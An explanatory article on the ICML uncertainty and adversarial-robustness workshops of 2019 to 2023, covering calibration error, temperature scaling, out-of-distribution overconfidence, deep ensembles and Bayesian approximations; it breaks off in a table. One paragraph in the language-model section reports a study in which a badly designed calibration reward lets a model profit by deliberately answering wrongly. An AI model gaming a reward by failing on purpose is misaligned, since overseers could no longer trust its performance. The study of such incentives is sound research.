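# ICML workshops on uncertainty, robustness and adversarial machine learning, 2019 to 2023

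## Background: overconfident networks and the 2017 calibration paper

Between 2019 and 2023, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual research conferences, hosted five one-day workshops on when people can trust the output of neural networks. The workshops from 2019 to 2021 were called Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning (UDL), and those in 2022 and 2023 were called New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning (AdvML-Frontiers). A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure fits to examples. The usual test case is the image classifier, a network that takes a photograph and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list.

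An ICML workshop is smaller and less formal than the main conference. Volunteer researchers propose workshops, and a committee chooses among the proposals. For 2023, ICML asked for two-page proposals and listed ten selection criteria, including fit with the conference, novelty, the organisers' expertise, the diversity of organisers and speakers, and room for contributed work and discussion. Every workshop had to last one day, and the conference did not pay speakers' travel costs. Workshop papers usually get a lighter review than conference papers and are non-archival, so researchers can still publish them at a conference or in a journal. Many are early versions of later papers, and acceptance at a workshop is weaker evidence for a result than acceptance at the conference.

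### Three ways a classifier fails

Suppose a classifier for bird species gives its top choice a probability of 0.9 on each of a thousand photographs, and 750 of those choices are right. The choices may still be useful, but the probability is too high, and anyone who relies on it to decide which photographs to check by hand will check too few.

Given a photograph of a lorry, the same classifier still outputs some bird species, possibly with high confidence, because its list contains only birds and its probabilities must add up to one. The lorry is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike anything in the training data, and OOD detection is the task of recognising such inputs. Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, is a milder form of the same problem. For example, the photographs may still show birds, but through fog or a cheap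 lens. Researchers often test how well models handle such shifts with ImageNet-C, a copy of the thousand-class photograph collection ImageNet with blur, pixelation, compression artefacts and other damage added at five levels of severity.

The remaining failure occurs when an attacker alters an input on purpose. For example, an attacker might change the pixels in a photograph of a sparrow by amounts too small for a person to notice, choosing the changes so that the classifier outputs "eagle". The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Good average results on foggy pictures are weak evidence that a classifier will withstand an attack, because the attacker searches for the change that does the most harm, whereas fog isn't chosen to cause errors.

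### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p is correct, and this holds for every p between 0 and 1. No finite test set allows a direct check, because hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence. In practice researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the mean confidence with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE), which Naeini and colleagues introduced in 2015, averages the gaps:

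ECE = sum over bins of (bin size / n) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Here n is the total number of predictions. Take 100 predictions, of which 60 have confidence 0.9 and 40 have confidence 0.6. If 45 of the 60 are right, the accuracy in that bin is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. If 22 of the 40 are right, the accuracy is 0.55 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be poor. If a dataset has ten equally common species, a classifier that always answers "sparrow" with confidence 0.1 is right a tenth of the time, so its ECE is zero. ECE also takes the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so on its own it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

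### What Guo and colleagues found

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., ICML 2017) reported that this no longer held. All four authors were at Cornell University, and the senior author, Kilian Weinberger, gave a keynote at the 2019 workshop.

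The 2017 calibration paper first compares LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet is much more accurate, with an error rate of 27.8% against LeNet's 44.9%. But its expected calibration error (ECE) is 16.5% against LeNet's 4.9%, and its average confidence is well above its accuracy.

The full study covers 19 pairings of network and dataset. The image datasets are ImageNet, the two CIFAR sets, and sets of bird species, car models and house numbers. Guo and colleagues tested mostly ResNets and related architectures, such as Wide ResNets and DenseNets, on these images, and trained smaller networks on news articles and film reviews. ECE was mostly between 4% and 10%. It was below 1% only for the house numbers and one set of Reuters news articles, both easy tasks with error rates of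 2% to 3%.

They looked for causes by varying one design choice at a time. Making a ResNet deeper or wider raised its ECE substantially, even where it lowered the classification error. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between layers to make training smoother, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Designers had meanwhile been reducing weight decay, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much as earlier ones.

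The proposed explanation is based on the training loss. These networks learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for each image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the right class. A correct answer with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and one with probability 0.99 has a loss of 0.010. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by pushing those probabilities towards 1, and few training mistakes remain to counteract this. On new images, the network makes more mistakes, and a wrong answer with probability 0.99 leaves at most 0.01 for the right class, giving a loss of at least 4.6. Results from a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this explanation. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on the same images rose, so its probabilities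 got worse even as its accuracy improved.

Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation, and network size cannot fully explain overconfidence. Bai and colleagues showed that even logistic regression, a far simpler model, is overconfident when there is plenty of data and few parameters (cited in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025).

### Temperature scaling

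The remedy that made the paper famous requires no retraining. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling puts a single division in front of that step:

probabilities = softmax(z / T)

where z is the list of scores and T, the temperature, is one positive number for all classes and all inputs. Take three classes with scores 4, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the top class gets 54.6 / 58.3, or about 0.94. At T = 2 the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, the exponentials become 7.4, 1.6 and 1, and the top class gets about 0.74. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities instead, and a very high one flattens them towards a third each.

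Dividing the scores by a positive number does not change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. They also traced the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter adjustment to test whether probability forecasts were calibrated.

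T is fitted on held-out data, labelled examples on which the network did not train. With the weights frozen, one computes the scores for these examples and picks the T that gives the lowest average negative log-likelihood. This search over one number has a single best answer and takes a fraction of a second. Fitting T on the training set would not work. As Mattei and Loureiro show, if the classifier gets every example right, the loss keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, so the fit would make an overconfident network even more confident. The same can happen if the held-out set is too small. The method also assumes that later inputs resemble the held-out ones, and it can fail badly under distribution shift, a problem taken up at the 2019 workshop.

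Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with five alternatives, all of which also use held-out data:

- Histogram binning replaces every confidence in a bin with the frequency observed there.
- Isotonic regression chooses the bin edges as well, on condition that the corrected value never falls as the raw confidence rises.
- Bayesian Binning into Quantiles averages over many ways of drawing the bins.
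- Matrix scaling multiplies the list of scores by a full matrix and adds an offset for each class.
- Vector scaling does the same with only one multiplier per class.

Three rows from the results of Guo and colleagues, with ECE in per cent, show the range of outcomes:

| Network and dataset | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 25.49 |
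| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 6.28 | 1.99 | 4.52 | did not converge |
| Averaging network, Reuters | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.58 |

Matrix scaling did badly because it has too many parameters for the held-out data. With 100 classes the matrix has 10,000 entries, and the held-out set for CIFAR-100 had 5,000 images. Histogram binning reduced calibration error fairly well, but it can change the predicted class, and on ImageNet it raised the DenseNet's error rate from 22.6% to 48.3%. On Reuters calibration error was already low, and temperature scaling increased it very slightly.

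The paper's claim that temperature scaling beat every other method on the image tasks is slightly overstated. By the paper's own figures, the method had the lowest ECE in 10 of 15 image rows, and it was never more than about 0.6 points behind in the other five. Vector scaling could have given each class its own multiplier, but it ended up with nearly the same one for all. This suggests that most of the miscalibration in these networks was a uniform excess of confidence, which is why a single number could remove it.

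### Do newer networks follow the 2017 trends?

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families at Google and found that calibration did not generally worsen as networks became larger and more accurate. Two recent families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, and they kept their lead over older designs after temperature scaling. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets rely on.

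The old pattern partly held within families, where larger models tended to have a somewhat higher ECE than smaller ones on ordinary ImageNet photographs, along with a lower error rate. On heavily corrupted photographs, the larger models were better calibrated in most families. The amount of training data made little difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet-based model whose initial training had used 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images; after temperature scaling, their ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Architecture therefore seemed the most likely explanation for the differences in calibration, though mostly because other explanations had been ruled out.

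They also asked how much differences in calibration matter to a user. They considered a system that can pass its least confident cases to a person at a fixed cost, and compared two models. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model cost less to run as long as the system passed on no more than about 70% of cases. In this setting, a small advantage in calibration did not make up for worse accuracy, though other cost structures could give another answer.

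The improvement did not last, at least in that form. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, examined a later generation of image models and found them underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% on ImageNet and an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021. The ECE of the newer models fell on corrupted images because corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, which offset their underconfidence, so the fall is not a sign of robustness. These results make it hard to defend a simple trend in calibration in either direction.

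Comparisons like these also depend on how one computes ECE. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. The choice matters because the estimate has two opposing biases. Wide bins can make ECE too low because opposite errors cancel. If half of a bin's predictions are overconfident by 0.1 and half are underconfident by 0.1, the bin's gap is zero. Bins with few predictions tend to make ECE too high because it counts chance differences between accuracy and confidence as miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.5, their accuracy will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.04 through chance alone. At confidence 0.95 the typical difference is under 0.02, so chance inflates the ECE of weak models more than that of strong ones.

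Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for one family of ResNets and got a nearly straight line, which sloped upwards or downwards depending on the number of bins. The same models could therefore support either the claim that accuracy helps calibration or the claim that it hurts. The ranking of model families held up when they checked it with two measures that need no bins: the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. However, both measures reflect accuracy as well as calibration, so they cannot simply replace ECE.

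### Language models

A language model can phrase one answer in many ways, which makes its confidence in the answer harder to measure. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. By this measure, models that had only had their initial training on text were well calibrated when they answered directly. Later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred or correct answers, often made them overconfident, and step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics problems. Another approach is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but the results vary widely with the questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had ECEs of about 0.07, close behind a human tester, while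 Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.20. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its mean estimate was 0.617 and its success rate 0.103, for an ECE of 0.513, though choosing only problems the model was optimistic about was bound to bias the result towards overconfidence.

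Overconfidence arises partly because a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied schemes that also reward accurate confidence, and found that poorly designed ones backfire. If the reward consists only of a penalty equal to the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, an honest attempt at a question with a 60% chance of success receives an average penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer at near-zero confidence receives almost none. Adding a reward of 1 for correct answers removes the incentive to fail on purpose.

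## The 2019 workshop on uncertainty and robustness

UDL's forerunner, the Uncertainty in Deep Learning workshop, met on 10 August 2018 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in Monterey, California. UAI's *Workshops* (2018) lists its organisers as Andrew Wilson of Cornell, Balaji Lakshminarayanan of DeepMind, Dustin Tran of Columbia and Google, and Matt Hoffman of Google. Its topics already included calibration and distribution shift, but most concerned probabilistic modelling: Bayesian neural networks, ensembles, Gaussian processes, latent-variable models, and uses such as active learning, in which a model picks the next examples for people to label.

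Only Lakshminarayanan stayed on as an organiser in 2019. The others that year were Yixuan (Sharon) Li of Facebook AI, Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and Justin Gilmer of Google Brain. In their call for papers, ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2019), they left out Gaussian processes, latent-variable models and active learning. They added OOD detection, robustness to corrupted and adversarial inputs, security, and open-set recognition, the task of classifying known things while rejecting unknown ones. The call named four problem areas:

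- learning algorithms that withstand changes in the input data, for example by detecting OOD inputs
- ways to estimate and calibrate a network's confidence
- robustness to adversarial and non-adversarial corruptions
- applications of uncertainty, such as self-driving cars and medical imaging

### The programme

The workshop took place on Friday 14 June 2019 in Long Beach, California. The workshop book (ICML, 2019) lists five keynotes, six ten-minute contributed talks, two poster sessions, a panel, and a fifty-minute spotlight session with 45 names.

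Max Welling gave the first keynote, on a Bayesian method that places prior assumptions on how data points relate to one another instead of on the network's weights. Kilian Weinberger spoke on calibration and fairness, Suchi Saria on the safety of black-box predictors, and Dawn Song on adversarial machine learning. Terrance Boult, who spoke last, argued that classic open-set methods don't really solve the problem of unknown inputs, and described his group's attack that defeats OpenMax, its own first open-set network. Dietterich then moderated a panel of Welling, Weinberger, Song and Boult.

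A separate workshop on the security and privacy of machine learning met on the same day, so anyone interested in attacks had to choose between the two workshops.

### Weinberger on calibration and fairness

Weinberger's abstract in the ICML book begins with the message of the 2017 calibration paper, that deep networks are badly calibrated and that this is easy to fix. It then turns to a harder problem, which is that people often want a calibrated model to also make errors equally often in different population groups. Weinberger claimed that calibration is compatible with only one equal-error constraint at a time, such as equal false-negative rates.

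A little algebra shows why. Suppose a model predicts which patients have a disease, and a share μ of some group has it. Let the false-negative rate be the average probability of being healthy that the model gives to ill patients, and let the false-positive rate be the average probability of being ill that it gives to healthy ones. If the model is calibrated within the group, its average prediction there equals μ, and it follows that

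false-positive rate = μ / (1 − μ) × false-negative rate

If half of group A and a fifth of group B are ill, equal false-negative rates of 0.3 mean false-positive rates of 0.3 in A and 0.075 in B. Only equal disease rates or perfect predictions avoid this conflict.

Weinberger reported that no algorithm satisfying even the one permitted constraint can do better than taking an existing classifier and randomising a percentage of its predictions. If the false-negative rate is 0.3 in group A and 0.2 in group B, for example, one can pick a random sixth of group B and give each of those patients the group's base rate, 0.2, as their prediction. The model is still calibrated and group B's false-negative rate rises to 0.3 to match group A's, but group B is worse off and group A is no better off.

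### Why ReLU networks grow confident far from the data

In the next talk, Maksym Andriushchenko presented a short version of a conference paper about a kind of overconfidence that isn't easy to fix. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, become almost certain of their answers as inputs move away from the training data.

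A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A classifier built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many convex regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it travels outwards along a straight ray. A straight line can't leave a convex region and re-enter it, and the number of regions is finite, so beyond some point the ray stays in one region for good. From there on, the gap between the scores of classes k and l is

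gap = α (v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)

where v_k and a_k are the slopes and the constant for class k in that region. Unless two classes have identical slopes, which hardly ever happens in a trained network, the top score pulls away from the others in proportion to α for almost every x. Softmax then pushes its probability towards 1. With two classes, a slope term of 0.2 and equal constants, the confidence is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50.

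Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because it divides the gap by a fixed T, which a larger α offsets. The architecture causes the problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores decrease with distance from the training examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

The theorem needs unbounded inputs, so it doesn't directly cover images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. The effect still appears in practice. The researchers scaled up random noise until a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, and the median scaling factor was only 8.1. After they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the network was still over 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

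Their remedy is to fill half of each training batch with noise images and add a penalty to the loss for high confidence in any class on them. A network trained this way could learn low confidence on plain noise and still be very confident about slightly altered noise. The full method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the version on which the network is most confident, and penalises its confidence on that version. This step comes from adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it as it learns.

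On CIFAR-10, ACET reduced mean confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and from 1.000 to 0.112 on noise altered to raise confidence. Test error was 8.44%, against 8.87% with ordinary training. Mean confidence fell from 0.800 to 0.263 on pictures of house numbers, but it stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10. The method lowers a network's confidence on noise and on some images unlike its training data, but it does little when an unfamiliar object appears in a familiar-looking photograph, which is arguably the case that matters most in use.

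### Testing confidence on shifted data

Deployed models encounter degraded inputs more often than inputs infinitely far from their training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich, two of the workshop's organisers, had just published sets of artificially corrupted images at another 2019 conference to test how models handle such degradation. The best known is ImageNet-C. A blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, so the original labels remain valid and researchers can measure accuracy and calibration as the damage increases.

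In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used these corruptions for the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. Lakshminarayanan was a co-author. Yaniv Ovadia gave a spotlight presentation at the workshop, probably on this paper, though the programme doesn't list titles for the spotlights.

The comparison covered seven methods. The baseline was the network's ordinary softmax probability, and temperature scaling was the simplest correction to it. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random part of the network on each of many passes and averages the predictions. Stochastic variational inference is an approximate Bayesian method. Two variants needed less computation because they applied dropout or variational inference to the last layer only.

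The remaining method was the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell had proposed in 2017. It averages the predictions of several networks, ten in this study, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions tend to agree where the training data determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere. If three networks assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 to a class, averaging gives a less confident prediction of 0.68.

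For images, Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 types of corruption at five intensities, 80 combinations in all. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE, in per cent, across the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
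| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling still reduced ECE on these corrupted images, but the remaining ECE rose sharply as the corruption worsened, and the share it removed shrank. On CIFAR-10, that share was about 61% at the median but only 38% at the upper quartile. A temperature fitted on clean images corrects the overconfidence on those images, but corrupted images need a larger correction. The researchers also tested a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, simulating shift by replacing some of the category labels at random. There, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

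Deep ensembles did best overall, and their lead was largest under heavy shift. Doubling the width of a single network brought no improvement under medium or heavy shift, so size alone doesn't explain the lead. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ones, but it needed about five times the computation of a single network. On the advertising data, the ensemble had the best median Brier score, but its ECE of 10.0% was no better than the plain network's. Variational inference did best on shifted handwritten digits, but it was hard to get working on datasets as large as ImageNet.

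No method solved the problem. The hardest test used DNA from ten known classes of bacteria mixed with DNA from 60 unknown ones. Even with the best method, predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

Tests with artificial blur and noise may poorly predict what happens when a hospital buys a new scanner, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real shifts in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts that included new scanners for mammograms, different staining of tissue samples, and wildlife cameras in new places. Ensembles of only three models were again better calibrated under shift than single models, whichever correction the researchers combined them with.

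Findings on temperature scaling changed more. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it became one of the most reliable options for a single model if the data used to fit T included a few images unrelated to the task. They added photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary held-out images, which helped even when the task was reading chest X-rays. This method did at least as well as a recent one designed for shifted data. Starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, also gave better calibration than training from scratch.

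These gains often came with worse calibration on ordinary, unshifted data, probably because the unrelated images raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence everywhere, including where it was about right. That would also fit the finding that adding the texture images often worsened calibration in ensembles, where averaging already lowers confidence. For ensembles, fitting an ordinary temperature for each network and then averaging worked best under shift. Anyone deploying a model therefore has to decide how much shift to expect, which can't be determined from the held-out data.

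### The dispute over Bayesian approximations

A Bayesian neural network is a more principled way to reach the same goal. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training, and updates it with the data to get a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data well. It then averages its predictions over the posterior. If many settings of the weights fit the data but give different predictions for a new input, the averaged prediction is appropriately uncertain.

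Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly. For very small networks, researchers use a slow sampling method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as the reference. Larger networks need cruder approximations, and three consecutive talks at the workshop dealt with how good these are. In one of them, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson restricted the Bayesian calculation to a few directions in the space of weights, such as those along which the weights had moved most during training. In the abstract printed by ICML, they reported accurate predictions and well-calibrated uncertainty on both regression (predicting a number) and image classification.

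The other two talks were much more sceptical. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, examined mean-field variational inference, a popular approximation that gives each weight an independent bell curve and fits these curves as closely as possible to the posterior. They trained a small network on two separate clusters of points. The error bars should widen in the gap between the clusters, and they did with HMC, but with the mean-field approximation they were about as narrow there as at the data.

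For a simplified case, the researchers proved that this is unavoidable. Take a network with one layer of ReLUs, fixed input weights and independent output weights W_i. The variance of its output at x is

Var[y(x)] = Σ Var[W_i] φ_i(x)² + Var[b]

where φ_i(x) is the output of the i-th ReLU and b is a constant offset with its own uncertainty. Each squared term is a convex function of x, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between two of its points, and a sum of convex functions is convex. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it can't exceed 0.01 anywhere between them. Dependence between the weights would add further terms to the formula and remove the restriction. Intuitively, a curve that is free to move in the gap but pinned at the data requires a change in one weight to be offset by changes in others, and independent weights can't coordinate in this way.

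Foong and colleagues then showed that standard tests do not reveal the problem. Researchers usually split a dataset at random, which leaves no gaps. When the team sorted the data by one input variable and held out the middle third, the mean-field method failed catastrophically on the standard energy and naval datasets, although it had been among the best on random splits. The linearised Laplace approximation, a technique from the early 1990s, performed well on both kinds of split. It trains a network in the normal way, fits a bell-shaped distribution around the resulting weights, and treats the network as linear in its weights near that point. However, the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of weights, and the networks in these tests had only 50 units per layer.

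In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) criticized more broadly how the field measured success. They compared ten methods with HMC on small artificial problems. In one, the training data again had a gap, and a method called probabilistic backpropagation gave far narrower error bars than HMC but a better average log-likelihood on test data (−0.25 against −0.42). The true curve happened to run smoothly through the gap, close to the method's best guess, so its unjustified confidence did not lower its score. A good test score can therefore result from a chance match between the data and a bad approximation.

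The two papers are in some tension. If assuming independence between weights is to blame, methods that model the dependence should do better, but Yao and colleagues found that such methods did not reliably come closer to the true posterior. They suggested that the posteriors in their experiments lacked the kinds of dependence these methods can represent. Their results are somewhat more favorable to the methods than their summary suggests. On a second problem, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 46% of the time with a standard mean-field method, 63% to 65% with three methods that model dependence, and only 86% with HMC. Foong and colleagues found that allowing full dependence widened the error bars in the gap but gave poor results on real data, probably because the larger approximation was hard to fit. Dependence therefore seems necessary for good uncertainty in the gap, but allowing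 for it doesn't guarantee a good fit.

Deep ensembles also performed worse in this comparison than on corrupted images. They did well when their members had learned different functions, and badly when training led all of them to nearly the same one. However, Yao and colleagues measured how closely a method matched the exact Bayesian answer on a toy problem, while Ovadia and colleagues measured how well its confidence matched its accuracy on large datasets. The second measure is more relevant to someone deploying an image classifier.

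*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) later reported that Monte Carlo dropout has the same fault as mean-field methods, and that both are often more confident between clusters of data than at them. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), however, a three-layer mean-field network did show extra uncertainty between clusters, though less than HMC. The limitation may therefore be most severe in shallow networks.

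## The 2020 and 2021 workshops on uncertainty and robustness

The next two UDL workshops took place online. For 2020, Jasper Snoek of Google Brain replaced Gilmer as an organiser, while Li, Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks and Dietterich stayed on. In *Call for Papers*, Lakshminarayanan (2020) gave the date as 17 or 18 July and asked for papers of up to four pages. The keynote speakers included Matthias Hein, Raquel Urtasun and Justin Gilmer. ICML's *Poster Session* lists 140 papers, most with a link to a video call where visitors could meet the authors.

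In 2021 the workshop met on Friday 23 July. Silvia Chiappa of DeepMind and Sebastian Nowozin of Microsoft Research joined the five organisers from the year before. The programme published by ICML has six contributed talks, a panel and more than 100 posters, with one live poster session timed for Europe and Asia and another for America. There were five invited talks:

- Dustin Tran on "Uncertainty Modeling from 50M to 1B", presumably a reference to the number of weights
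- Alec Radford on robustness and CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions
- Shiori Sagawa on methods and benchmarks for distribution shift
- Nazneen Rajani on evaluating deep learning models, with applications to language
- Jinwoo Shin on contrastive learning, a way of training networks by comparing examples, as a means of detecting novel inputs

The call for papers for ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)* changed each year. In 2019, one aim was robustness to adversarial and non-adversarial corruptions. In 2020, the organisers broadened this to performance on shifted data in general, including changes of time, place and hardware, and added benchmarks for distribution shift as an aim. In 2021, they added causal mechanisms, hoping that networks that learn what causes an outcome would perform better when circumstances change. ICML's listing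 described mechanisms that "can guarantee robustness", whereas the 2021 workshop site mentioned only improving it. No title in the programme contains the word "causal", though a few posters dealt with invariant prediction, a related approach that looks for patterns that hold in every training environment.

### Rejecting attacked inputs

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kind of attack used in training. If the training attacks can change each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network learns to answer correctly and confidently within that limit, but an attack just beyond it often succeeds. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) suggested that requiring high confidence causes this failure, because a network can't sensibly extend a confident answer to ever larger changes. Their method, which also appeared at the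 main ICML conference in 2020, trains the network to become less confident as the attack grows, so that a system can reject the attacked input instead of classifying it.

Half of each training batch consists of ordinary images with their usual labels. The other half consists of attacked images, for which the network learns to give the right class the probability

target = λ + (1 − λ) / K, with λ = (1 − d/ε)^10

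and to divide the rest equally among the other classes. Here K is the number of classes, d is the largest change to any pixel and ε is the limit on d. With ten classes, the target is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 at a tenth of the limit and 0.10, the same as guessing, at half the limit. The network has no incentive to become confident again beyond the limit. Stutz and colleagues then set the rejection threshold so that at least 99% of the correctly classified ordinary images pass.

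On photographs of house numbers, they tried an attack that limits the overall size of the change instead of the change per pixel. Neither their network nor the one given standard adversarial training had trained on such attacks. Their network's error rate among accepted images was 29.0%, against 99.4% for the other. On CIFAR-10, their method was slightly worse than standard adversarial training against the per-pixel attack used in training (68.4% against 62.7%), and both networks failed almost completely when the limit per pixel doubled. Their method reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images less, with an error rate of 10.1% before any rejection, against 16.6%.

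These figures depend on how thoroughly the evaluators attack the model. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with a total of 84 restarts, and counted an image as a failure if any run succeeded. On the house numbers, with the familiar attack, the error rate was 23.6% for the best single run but 39.1% for all runs together. The gap was much smaller for standard adversarial training, at 52.1% and 56.0%. A defence that takes many attempts to break is easy to overrate, and stronger attacks might raise its error rate further.

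### Adapting without labels

A self-driving car in fog can't reject every frame. But fog usually lasts a while, so the car's network receives many similar images, and it can adapt to them even though nobody has labelled them. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) did this by changing only the batch normalisation, which relies on the mean and variance of the network's internal signals on the training images. Fog changes the signals, so the old values no longer fit. The remedy is to mix in values computed from the new images:

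mean used = (N × training mean + n × new mean) / (N + n)

The variance follows the same rule. Here n is the number of new images, and N sets how much weight the training data keep. With N = 16 and eight new images, the mean of the new images gets a third of the weight.

Schneider and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet-C by mean corruption error, which divides a model's error rates by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. A score of 100% means the model does no better than AlexNet. Adaptation reduced the score of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 62.2% and raised its accuracy on the corrupted images from 39.2% to 50.7%. Adapting to a single new image reduced the score to 71.4%, and about 16 to 32 images gave the full benefit. Adaptation improved all 25 ready-made networks they tested. A team including Lakshminarayanan and Snoek presented an evaluation of the same technique at the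 workshop.

The benefit vanished for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, and the largest network's score worsened from 45.7% to 47.3%. The experiments also grouped images by type and severity of corruption, which resembles a long sandstorm or a dirty lens more than a stream of unrelated photographs.

### Accuracy on the Line

Whereas adaptation changes a model after the data have shifted, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) examines whether one can predict, before any shift, which models will do well. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and tested each on new examples from its training distribution and on shifted data. They plotted one accuracy against the other on probit scales, which stretch differences near 0% and 100%, and the points often fell close to a straight line. The table gives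 R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
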